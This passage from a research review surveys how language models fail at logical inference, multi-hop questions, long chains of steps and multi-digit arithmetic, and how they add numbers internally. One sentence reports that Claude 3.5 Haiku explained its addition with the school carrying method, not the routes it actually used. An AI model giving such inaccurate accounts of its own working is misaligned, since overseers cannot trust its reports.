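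Later studies have mostly found the same bias. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists several, including one that found it in the inference rules of propositional logic as well as in syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, half of which used nonsense words such as "blargs". On average, the models were 10.8 points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. But the gap was under two points for four of the best models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6, which all scored at least 99% overall.

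The average probably overstates the effect of belief. Poddar and colleagues count nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so 64 of the 82 syllogisms where logic and belief "agree" are invalid, while 58 of the 78 where they "conflict" are valid. A model that called everything invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a 52-point gap unrelated to belief. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap, 46.9 points, but it accepted only 16% of the valid syllogisms, so most of its gap probably comes from a tendency to call syllogisms invalid. Gemma 3 27B tended to call them valid and had a gap of −13.7 points.

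The near-perfect scores of the top models don't have this problem, but it's less clear what those models do differently. Although the prompt asked for one word, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-OSS-20B reason before they answer by default, so their results don't show that direct answers are free of bias. Reasoning doesn't guarantee a higher score either, since the thinking version of Qwen3-Next scored 72.7% and the ordinary version scored 79.4%.

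Training can remove the bias from a much simpler system. In the SemEval-2026 Task 11 competition, teams judged syllogisms whose content could agree or clash with common knowledge. The score was accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE, the content effect, is the average of two accuracy gaps, one between valid and invalid arguments and the other between plausible and implausible ones (*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026). On the hardest part, the system in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) got 89.06% right, but a content effect of 2.89 reduced its score to 37.8. On the English part, it got every syllogism right with no content effect. The system is a language model trained on artificial syllogisms generated from rules. This training produces a specialist in syllogisms, but the result shows that a neural network can learn to judge an argument's form and ignore whether its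 conclusion is true.

### Common tasks and rare ones

A broader explanation for these habits is that models learn from text, so they do best at tasks that appear often in it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* by comparing common tasks with rare ones that are equally simple.

One pair uses the formula (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and so appears all over the internet. The other formula, (7/5)x + 31, has no particular use. Each needs one multiplication and one addition. Take x = 328:

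- The common formula gives 590.4 + 32 = 622.4, and GPT-4 answered 622.4.
- The rare formula gives 459.2 + 31 = 490.2, and GPT-4 answered 457.6.

Over the whole test, GPT-4 got 33% right with the common formula and 0% with the rare one. GPT-4 might have done better with the common formula because its answers were more familiar numbers, so McCoy and colleagues ran another version in which both formulas led to the same answers. GPT-4 then got 44% right with the common formula and 0% with the rare one.

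GPT-4 may have remembered pairs of temperatures instead of calculating. Recall doesn't explain the sorting tests as easily. GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse alphabetical order, and alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in a large sample of web text. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% respectively, so sorting backwards isn't hard in itself.

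The probability of the answer also affects accuracy. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time if it wasn't.

Frequency doesn't fully predict accuracy. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in web text, and under 3% on all the others. But it did better on 1 and 3 than on 13, the most common of the three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of shifts, which is possible but hard to check.

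Reasoning models reduce the problem but don't remove it. In McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks, but the gap returned when the tasks got harder, for example when every word to be sorted began with the letter i. On the decoding test, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% when the hidden message was an improbable sentence to 92% when it was a probable one. The rare version sometimes took more thinking tokens even when accuracy was nearly equal. When o1 made words from the second letters of the words in a list, it was right 99.9% of the time, against 100% for first letters, but it used far more tokens.

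This account would help explain why language inference is easier than arithmetic. Words like "dog" and "animal", or "buy" and "own", often appear together in ordinary text, while almost any particular twenty-digit sum is new to the model. But McCoy and colleagues compared common and rare versions of one task, not inference with arithmetic. Long sums are also harder because they take more steps, regardless of how rare they are. Frequency is probably part of the explanation, but no one has measured how large a part.

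McKenna and colleagues found that models lean towards "entails" when the verb phrase in the premise is rarer than the one in the conclusion. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, because specific words tend to be rarer than the general ones they entail, as with "sprinting" and "running". But it also produces mistakes. When the researchers replaced names with placeholders, so that the models couldn't rely on remembered facts, the models wrongly affirmed an entailment 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the premise had the rarer verb phrase.

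### Negation, quantifiers and unfamiliar content

In MNLI, a model can get the right label from the word "not", but current models often fail to act on the word when answering questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and negated them, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid is a correct answer. The eight models tested repeated their original answers 37% to 71% of the time, with Claude Sonnet 5 doing so in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%.

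Strangely, models were more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues looked inside four open models to find out why. The "not" weakens the signal for the original answer ("Madrid") and strengthens other answers of the same type ("Paris"), but if the signal for "Madrid" is strong enough, the model still gives that answer. People, by contrast, seem to recall the original answer first and then use it to decide what to exclude. These are odd questions to ask, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often a model misreads a "not" in ordinary use. Elkins and Chun (2026) ran an audit that was closer to ordinary use. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that, in their audit, open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and every time under compound negation.

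"Not" sometimes causes difficulty because it has more than one meaning. If a patient's record doesn't mention a penicillin allergy, one reader will conclude that the patient isn't allergic and another that nobody knows. *Not What You Meant* (2026) told models which reading to use and gave them sets of rules in plain English. The strongest open model got 59% to 74% right, depending on the reading. The open models were also sensitive to the order of the rules, which shouldn't matter, on more than half of the problems. Two frontier models got everything right on the main set, so the task seems solvable, at least for problems of that size.

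Accuracy varies similarly across models on quantifiers such as "all", "some" and "no". Gemini 2.5 Flash solved a set of 160 syllogisms almost perfectly, while Llama 3.2 1B scored 51.9% on the same set, about the same as tossing a coin. Syllogisms are harder when the subject matter is unfamiliar. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models given no examples scored between 23% and 70% on biomedical syllogisms.

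*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) goes further and argues that models remain far behind people at inference across unfamiliar subjects. Much of its evidence comes from older models, such as Llama 2 and BERT. BERT did much worse on sentence pairs unlike those it was trained on. Results on the fresh Wikipedia pairs from 2026 suggest that the claim is out of date for short, plain sentences, where the weakest of eight models got 93% right. It may well still hold for specialised subjects, which those pairs didn't cover.

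Premises that contradict common knowledge cause little trouble in a single step, as in the example of puddles and seas. Models have more trouble with text that looks familiar but differs from the version they know. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) rewrote well-known riddles to remove the trick, so that the plain answer was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 still reasoned as if there were a trick in 78% of trials, and GPT-5.4 did so in 68%. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided this. A floor plan that resembles a standard layout but has one thing moved could plausibly cause the same mistake, especially if the model has to combine several sentences to notice the change.

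## Combining several facts or operations in one answer

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and his wife was Yoko Ono. A model that writes out its steps can write "John Lennon" first, then use the name to find his spouse. If it answers immediately, it has to identify Lennon inside the network, early enough to leave some layers for finding his spouse.

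The limit is strict because each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, and the number of layers doesn't increase for harder questions. A multi-token answer doesn't help, because even the first token of "Yoko Ono" depends on both facts.

### Two lookups in one pass

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced questions like this one through six open models with between 32 and 80 layers. They copied the network's internal state at one word and one layer into a separate prompt, which made the model describe whatever the state contained. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, it had already found him by that layer. For the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they found this order:

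1. In the early layers, the state at the word "Imagine" comes to contain John Lennon.
2. In the middle layers, that information moves to the last word, "is", where the model has to produce its answer.
3. In the later layers, the state at "is" comes to contain Yoko Ono.

Models did the lookups in the same order when they failed, but tended to do them later. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate name first appeared around layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly and around layer 12 when it didn't. Biran and colleagues counted only failures where the model could answer both halves of the question separately, so missing knowledge wasn't the problem. Their method is approximate and found the intermediate name in only 41% to 78% of cases.

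A late lookup is a problem because the layers that remain may not hold the fact the model needs next. To test this, Biran and colleagues took the state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the network continue from there, which in effect gave it more layers. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and on which word's state they moved. These figures are generous because they counted an answer as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs. But a model is unlikely to produce the right name by chance, so this is good evidence that many of these failures come from running out of layers.

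The location of the facts matters for the same reason. If a model stores "the performer of Imagine is John Lennon" in layer 20 and "the spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono" in layer 10, then by the time it has identified Lennon, it has already passed the layer that stores the fact about his wife. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, they would be in the right order half the time. Bad ordering alone would therefore leave a model about 50% accurate, or better if it stores some facts more than once.

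Models don't always work through the intermediate step when a question combines two facts or operations. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for this step inside Llama 3 3B. When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite showed up clearly before the Spanish word did. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, there was no sign of the director. The model seems to have linked films directly to years. Both routes produced correct answers, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model joined two facts.

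### How often models join facts without writing

Khandelwal and Pavlick write that Press and colleagues first described the "compositionality gap" in 2022, after testing OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models often answered both separate questions correctly but the combined question wrongly. The gap is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those for which it answers both separate questions correctly.

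Khandelwal and Pavlick measured this gap again in newer models, using three verbal or factual tasks and one arithmetic task (add 100 to a number, then double it). In Llama 3 models, the gap shrank from 72% at 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between the 70-billion and 405-billion versions. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, and the reasoning model o4-mini, which could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, had a gap of 18%. The prompts gave ten examples and usually no explanation, so part of the gap may come from models failing to work out what the examples had in common.

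Real-world questions can also make models look better than they are. A model might answer "Yoko Ono" only because the name often appears near "Imagine". Biran and colleagues dropped any question that a model still answered correctly after they removed either the song or the word "performer". This removes questions that a model can answer with such crude guesses, but not those whose complete answer it has read somewhere. According to Balesni and colleagues, earlier work found that memorized answers explain much, but not all, of the success on two-hop questions.

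Invented facts solve this problem, because no model can have read them before. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 sets of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and trained four models on them, including GPT-4o. For 450 of the sets, the training also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine such facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts. They recalled those facts almost perfectly and combined them well when they wrote out the steps, but when they answered the combined questions directly, they did no better than chance.

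Balesni and colleagues then tried two changes to the training of Llama 3 8B, but neither worked. First, they trained the model to store the facts it needed first in its early layers and the others in later layers, which should have removed any ordering problem. They also trained it to represent the intermediate name internally.

Models could combine an invented fact with a familiar one. After learning that "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python", for example, a model could often say directly who created Kevin's favorite programming language. Models also succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. So models can sometimes take two steps in one pass, and the failure seems to depend on how they learned the facts. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial set-ups like theirs can make models look worse than they are.

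Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, studied how the ability to combine facts depends on training. They invented 100,000 people, gave each one attributes such as a birthday, a university and a friend, and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. The models got 97% of single facts right, but only about 1% of questions that combined two facts, such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added training sentences that combined two facts about some of the people without naming the friend. Accuracy rose to as much as 76% for those people and stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else, so the models had apparently learned more about particular people, not a general way to combine facts. Sentences that did name the friend made no difference on their own, which is surprising because they contain more information.

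These models had fewer than a billion parameters, but *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of public text. They answered simple birth-year questions almost perfectly, but most did little better than guessing on the two-hop version. Only the largest models reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

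The best commercial models do much better than this. Take the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but a model is unlikely to have seen the two facts together. On two-hop questions like this one in January 2026, GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-hop questions, they got 3.9%, 7% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four hops.

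Filler in the prompt, the numbers from 1 to 300, helped Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro reach their scores. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% on two hops and 18% on three. Filler can't add layers, since the model reads it all in one pass, but it does add places where the network can attempt the same lookups in parallel, so some that would otherwise fail might succeed. It is also unclear whether Gemini 3 Pro answered directly, because users can't switch its reasoning off. To limit reasoning, the opening of each answer was written for the model, the output was capped at 20 tokens, and any reply that came with reasoning was marked wrong. Its poor score on four hops suggests that it did little hidden reasoning.

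Without written steps, GPT-6 Astra can handle up to roughly four or five hops, even when some require fairly rare facts, while GPT-5.6 Sol can handle two or three. The failure of older models on two hops was therefore clearly not a fixed limit. One hypothesis for the improvement is that looping, in which a network runs through its layers more than once, helps a great deal with this kind of task. It would give the network another chance to use facts stored in its early layers, which is what Biran and colleagues did by hand.

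### Steps that wait and steps that don't

A model can look up some facts at the same time, so an extra fact doesn't always add a step. For example, it can look up the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died together, then add them. When answering directly, Claude Opus 4.5 added two such facts correctly 85.7% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro 89%.

Now suppose the question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the sum. For Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, the sum is 76 + 6 = 82 and the element is lead. Naming an element from its number is easy on its own, but here the model must first recall both facts and add them. On questions of this kind, Opus 4.5 scored 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 36%. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but that can't plausibly explain so large a drop. The number of sequential steps seems to matter much more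 than the number of facts.

Whether the facts are in the prompt also matters. When the prompt contained a table of the possible facts for each hop, and repeated both the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of four-hop ones. Most spatial questions also state the relevant facts in the prompt, so results on recalled facts probably understate how well models can answer them. The comparison isn't exact, though, because following a table only requires matching entries, while working out where a lamp is relative to a sofa, given that the lamp is left of the desk and the desk is above the sofa, requires combining two different relations.

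### Chaining two word problems

Models can have trouble with chained problems even when they write out their steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) joined pairs of grade-school math problems from GSM8K so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. In one pair, the first problem says that 27 unicorns are left in the world, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female, which makes 6 female Scottish unicorns. The second problem uses that 6 as the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches. Peter's locker is a quarter as big as Zack's, and Zack's is half as big as Timothy's, so Zack's is 24 cubic inches and Timothy's is 48.

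If its errors are independent, a model that solves 90% of each kind of problem should solve about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pairs. Hosseini and colleagues measured how far each model fell short of this product, and the table gives the results in percentage points.

| Family | Larger model | Shortfall | Smaller model | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o | 1.1 | GPT-4o mini | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Pro | 5.8 | Flash | 11.3 |
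| Llama 3 | 70B | 4.9 | 8B | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 18.0 | 9B | 37.3 |

GPT-4o did almost as well when it had to solve two problems in a row, so chaining problems doesn't inherently lower accuracy when a model writes its steps. The small models did far worse than their scores on single problems would predict. One of them, GPT-4o mini, scored above 90% on GSM8K, which would normally suggest that it had mastered grade-school mathematics.

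Hosseini and colleagues give two reasons why models do worse on linked problems. Some models got the first problem wrong more often when a second followed it, even though its solution was the same, so the extra text seems to have distracted them. Some also solved the first problem correctly but then failed on the second, which used its answer. Memorization of test questions doesn't seem to be the cause, since most models did about as well on problems with a changed number as on the originals.

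Training on more of the same problems didn't fix this. When Gemma 2 27B was trained on GSM8K solutions, its scores on both GSM8K and the pairs rose at first, but after 100 training steps its GSM8K score kept rising while its score on the pairs fell. Writing Python instead of prose helped the small models most, raising the score on the pairs by 69% for Llama 3 8B and 2% for Llama 3 70B, in relative terms. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the individual figures are now mainly of historical interest.

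### Computation graphs and *Faith and Fate*

The best-known study of longer chains is *Faith and Fate*, from 2023. Dziri and colleagues used computation graphs to measure the complexity of arithmetic and logic puzzles alike. Their graph for 7 × 49 starts from three inputs, the digits 7, 4 and 9, and computes six values from them:

| Value | Computed from | Longest path from an input |
|---|---|---|
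| 63 | 7 × 9 | 1 |
| 28 | 7 × 4 | 1 |
| 3 (the digit to write down) | 63 | 2 |
| 6 (the carry) | 63 | 2 |
| 34 | 28 + 6 | 3 |
| 343 | 34 and 3 | 4 |

The reasoning depth is the largest number in the last column, here 4. The graph also shows which steps depend on earlier ones. A solver can work out 63 and 28 in either order, or at the same time, but can't work out 34 until it has the carry.

Dziri and colleagues measure width by finding the shortest distance from an input to each value, then counting the values at the most common distance. In this graph, three values (3, 6 and 34) are two arrows from the nearest input, and no other distance has more, so the width is 3. They also calculate the average parallelism by dividing the total number of values by the depth, which gives 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 here.

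The study tested models on multiplying numbers with up to five digits, solving Einstein's riddle, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest total without choosing two neighbors. From 4, 5, 3, the best choice is 4 and 3, which add up to more than 5 alone. All three tasks have short, exact methods that people can learn.

Without special training, models did well on the smallest problems, but their accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy also fell as average parallelism rose.

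Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on the tasks to check whether it simply lacked practice. For multiplication, they used about 1.8 million question-answer pairs, covering almost every problem up to a certain size. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. They repeated the training with scratchpads, where the whole computation graph is written out before the answer. GPT-3 again scored near-perfectly on familiar sizes and failed completely on wider or deeper graphs. Training for much longer, at a cost of $50,000 for plain answers and $40,000 for scratchpads, didn't help either.

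Their explanation is that models match familiar pieces of the graph instead of learning the method. Their evidence is that when a model got a problem right, the partial computations it needed had appeared in training much more often than when it got one wrong. This correlation would also arise if practice on a partial computation made the model more reliable at it, as it does for people. The failure on larger problems is stronger evidence, because someone who has learned long multiplication can apply it to longer numbers, if slowly.

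The written work also supports their explanation. GPT-3 had not practised four-digit by two-digit multiplication, and when it got these problems right, the working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time, so those answers can't have come entirely from the working. Some digits of a product are also easy to get without the full calculation. The last digit of 123 × 456 depends only on 3 × 6 = 18, so it must be 8. Dziri and colleagues found that models learn such patterns, which explains why a wrong product often starts and ends correctly.

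In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues tested whether learning the parts of a task helps a model learn the whole. They trained a small Llama model from scratch on two of the same tasks and two new ones, together with the subtasks that make up each one. The model learned every subtask, but learning to combine them took more examples than all the subtasks put together. On one task, which involves jumping from word to word by matching letters, it took about ten times as many. Including the subtasks in training did not help significantly. A simple search program that already had the subtasks as building blocks learned the word-jumping task from a single example.

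Some of these results are more dated than others. Today's leading models write far longer and more careful solutions than the GPT-3 of 2023, and multiplication has difficulties that Einstein's riddle lacks. The computation graph is still useful because it gives the length of a chain whether its steps involve words or numbers.

### How small errors add up

*Faith and Fate* also includes a mathematical argument, and a simple version of it explains a good deal. Suppose a solution has n steps, the chance of an error at each step is p, and the errors are independent. Each step succeeds with probability 1 − p. Two steps both succeed with probability (1 − p)², three with probability (1 − p)³, and all n with probability

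(1 − p)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of getting all 100 steps of a problem right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. To get 90% of 100-step problems right, a model would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

The formula applies to any chain of steps, not only arithmetic. A hundred inferences that are each 99% reliable would fail as often as a hundred additions that are each 99% reliable. A typical test of natural-language inference requires one judgement, while a long sum requires dozens of dependent ones, so some of the difference between the two scores comes from the number of steps rather than the reliability of each step. The expected score on the paired word problems comes from the same formula with two steps, each with its own error rate. The shortfall that Hosseini and colleagues measured is the gap between this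 expected score and the models' actual score.

The formula assumes that a mistake always ruins the answer. Dziri and colleagues relax this. Let c be the largest chance that a wrong intermediate result becomes right again at the next step, and let s be the chance that the result is right so far. After one more step, the result is right if it was right and stayed right, or if it was wrong and recovered. So the new chance is at most

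(1 − p)s + c(1 − s).

As the steps repeat, the limit on success falls towards c ÷ (c + p). If recovery is impossible, this value is zero, which agrees with the simple formula. If errors and recoveries are equally likely, it is 50%. If recovery is nine times as likely as error, it is 90%, and the limit never falls below that, no matter how long the chain is.

Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than p, because a wrong number rarely turns into the right one by accident. This was reasonable for the models they tested, but it is less so for a reasoning model that checks its own work, because deliberate checking raises c.

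The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. A model that has learned carrying wrongly will repeat the mistake in every column, while one that has learned it correctly may make none. When errors cluster like this, more solutions are completely correct than the formula predicts for the same average error rate. The formula is better used as a rough warning about long chains than as a forecast for any particular model.

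### What theory rules out

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) tried to prove in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* that some chains are impossible for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They give one result for a single layer and another for any fixed number of layers.

The single-layer result is about a prompt that lists m people with their mothers and m women with their professions, then asks for the profession of John's mother. Within one layer, the model has to add all the information it needs from the rest of the prompt to its representation of the word "John" at once. That representation doesn't yet include the fact that John's mother is Helen, so the model can't select Helen's profession in particular. It has to add a summary of all the professions and pick out the right one afterwards.

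If the layer has H attention heads (the units that collect information from other tokens), and each gathers d numbers of b bits, the summary of the professions holds at most H(d + 1)b bits. Recording an arbitrary list of m professions, each chosen from m possibilities, takes m log₂ m bits. When the summary is smaller than that, at least two different lists must produce the same summary. These lists give at least one woman different professions, and if she is John's mother, the layer can't answer correctly for both lists.

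This result is certain because it rests on counting and needs no unproven conjecture, but its conditions are far from those of real models. With illustrative values of 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the summary holds 66,048 bits, so the theorem applies only to lists of more than about 5,300 people. Even then, the minimum error rate it guarantees is less than a third. Most importantly, real models have dozens of layers, and a second layer can use what the first one found. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their argument breaks down for several layers.

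Their result for many layers uses a different idea. They show that a program could carry out a transformer's calculation on a prompt of N tokens with an amount of memory proportional to log N. This is very little, roughly enough to remember a fixed number of positions in the prompt. Computer scientists call the class of problems solvable within this memory L. If a problem lies outside L, then no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every instance of it in one pass. Nobody has proved that the problems in question lie outside L, so the theorem depends on conjectures, and these differ from problem to problem:

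- Derivability asks whether a series of allowed steps leads from a given start to a given goal. A transformer can't solve it unless L = NL, where NL is the class of problems solvable in the same small memory by a machine that always guesses correctly when it has a choice. The same condition applies to 2-SAT, a simple kind of logic puzzle in which every clue offers two alternatives.
- Circuit evaluation means working out the result of a network of operations, as in a computation graph. Here the condition is L = P, where P is the class of problems solvable in a reasonable amount of time. It also applies to Horn SAT, which covers logic puzzles made of rules of the form "if these things are true, so is that".
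- Solving systems of equations in which only odd and even matter has the condition L = Mod 2L, which involves a more specialized class.

Most experts expect L to be different from NL and from P, so the limit probably holds. But it doesn't cover the two-hop questions. When each fact leads to exactly one other fact, as with a song, its performer and his wife, a program can follow the chain by remembering one position at a time. Derivability is hard because each step may offer several ways to continue. The theorem also sets no limit for prompts of any particular size, and Peng and colleagues note that it matters only when the chain is longer than about log N.

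Peng and colleagues' theorem relies on conjectures that compare what a machine can do with very little memory to what it can do with more resources. It does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the idea that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve.

The argument that a model needs many layers applies only to a single forward pass. A model that writes out its steps can use the text as memory, and the text can be as long as the problem requires.

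## How models add, and where carries and alignment fail

Adding two long numbers is a chain of very simple steps. Each column's carry goes into the next one on the left, so a model that answers directly, starting from the left, has to settle every carry that affects its first digits before it has written anything. Two sums show how far ahead it may need to look:

- 4,567 + 2,432 = 6,999
- 4,567 + 2,433 = 7,000

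The questions differ by one in the last digit, yet the answers have no digit in common. In the second sum, the units make 7 + 3 = 10, so 1 carries to the tens. The tens then make 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 and the hundreds make 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so 1 carries each time, and the thousands make 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. In the first sum, the units, tens and hundreds each make 9, so nothing carries and the thousands make 4 + 2 = 6. Whether the answer starts with 6 or 7 therefore depends on the last digit of the question.

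Researchers understand fairly well how models add small numbers, and they have good evidence of where models go wrong on long ones. They are less certain how the method relates to the errors.

### How models store small numbers

Addition is simplest when each number fits in one token, because the model doesn't have to align digits across tokens. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three open models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

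Kantamneni and Tegmark took GPT-J's internal states for each number from 0 to 360 and looked for patterns that repeat as the numbers rise. The strongest repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They added a period of 100, partly because our number system is based on ten, and a part that grows linearly with the number. For each period T, the model stores a number a roughly as the pair cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), which is a position on a circle with T marks. They call the whole shape a helix because the linear part stretches the circles out.

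Adding on a dial means turning it further, as when a clock goes from 10 to 3 after five hours. Here are the positions for 36 + 59:

| Marks on the dial | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

Neighboring numbers on the dial with 100 marks are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial with ten marks they are 36 degrees apart, which makes the last digit easy to read, but 95 and 85 share the same mark. Combining the dials identifies a number more reliably than using any one of them alone.

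To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, then replaced its internal state for the first number with a helix calculated for a different number. The model's internal score for the answer to the new sum rose by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 when they substituted the model's actual state for that number and 3.1 when they substituted a polynomial of the same size. Removing the helix from the state did about as much damage as removing the whole state. This is strong evidence that GPT-J relies on the helix to add. The helix worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so models probably store numbers in other ways too.

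In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the work happens in this order:

1. The early layers represent each number as a helix at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. Layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum.
4. Layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

The third step is the addition itself, which Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't fully explain. They suspect that the network uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they couldn't isolate that calculation.

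### Many partial answers at once

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons (units inside each layer that respond to particular patterns) in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They tested all four basic operations on problems where every number, including the answer, fit in one token. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the arithmetic right.

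Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it raises the scores of 158 and nearby numbers. Other neurons respond when, for example, the first number is even or the numbers fall within some range. No single neuron determines the answer, but many of them each raise the correct number's score a little, so it usually ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

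They tested the idea by switching neurons off. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 points on sums the rule applied to, and by less on other sums. Other rules still supported the right answer, so accuracy didn't collapse. Sums that the model got wrong had, if anything, more relevant neurons than sums it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The errors therefore seem to come from a small shortfall in total support for the right answer rather than from missing rules.

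Researchers at Anthropic found a similar split in a commercial model in 2025. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route estimates the answer as near 92. Another uses only the last digits, applying what is in effect a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers suppressed the signal that 36 ends in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one instead of these two routes.

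Kantamneni and Tegmark call the process an algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues say that models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memory. Much of this disagreement is about words, since a neuron that responds to even answers also tracks the answer's position on a dial with two marks. Both groups agree that models add small numbers by combining several approximate or partial results computed in parallel, which is what matters for errors.

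*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama 3.1 8B also uses this addition mechanism to answer questions about hours, days and months. It adds in base ten and then converts the result. To find the month six months after August, it would get 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. Models may well use the same mechanism, with the same weaknesses, to add distances in spatial questions, although the paper covers only times and dates.

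### From one token to many

The value of a token in a number depends on how many digits come after it. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so the token 185 stands for 1,850 at the start of 1854 and for 185,000 at the start of 185432. Before adding, the model has to work out which tokens belong together.

The model also has to pass carries between groups. In 185,432 + 236,891, the right-hand groups make 432 + 891 = 1,323, so the answer ends in 323 and 1 carries to the left. The left-hand groups then make 185 + 236 + 1 = 422, giving 422,323. But 422 is the first token the model writes, so it has to compute that 432 + 891 passes 1,000 before writing any of the right-hand group.

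The right-hand group is a dial problem, because the model needs only the remainder after dividing by 1,000. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), this is why models trained from scratch on sums of several tokens develop circular representations of numbers. Models trained on sums that fit in one token develop them only sometimes, depending on the details of the training procedure. Methods found inside one model therefore may not carry over to a model that splits numbers differently. Nikankin and colleagues give the same warning about models that read one digit at a time.

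The approximate route seems well suited to carries between small numbers, since "near 92 and ends in 5" includes the carry without calculating it. It should be less reliable when the right-hand group sums to very nearly 1,000, because a rough estimate isn't precise enough to separate 999 from 1,000. Commercial models' errors on long sums fit this expectation.

### What *AI-rithmetic* measured

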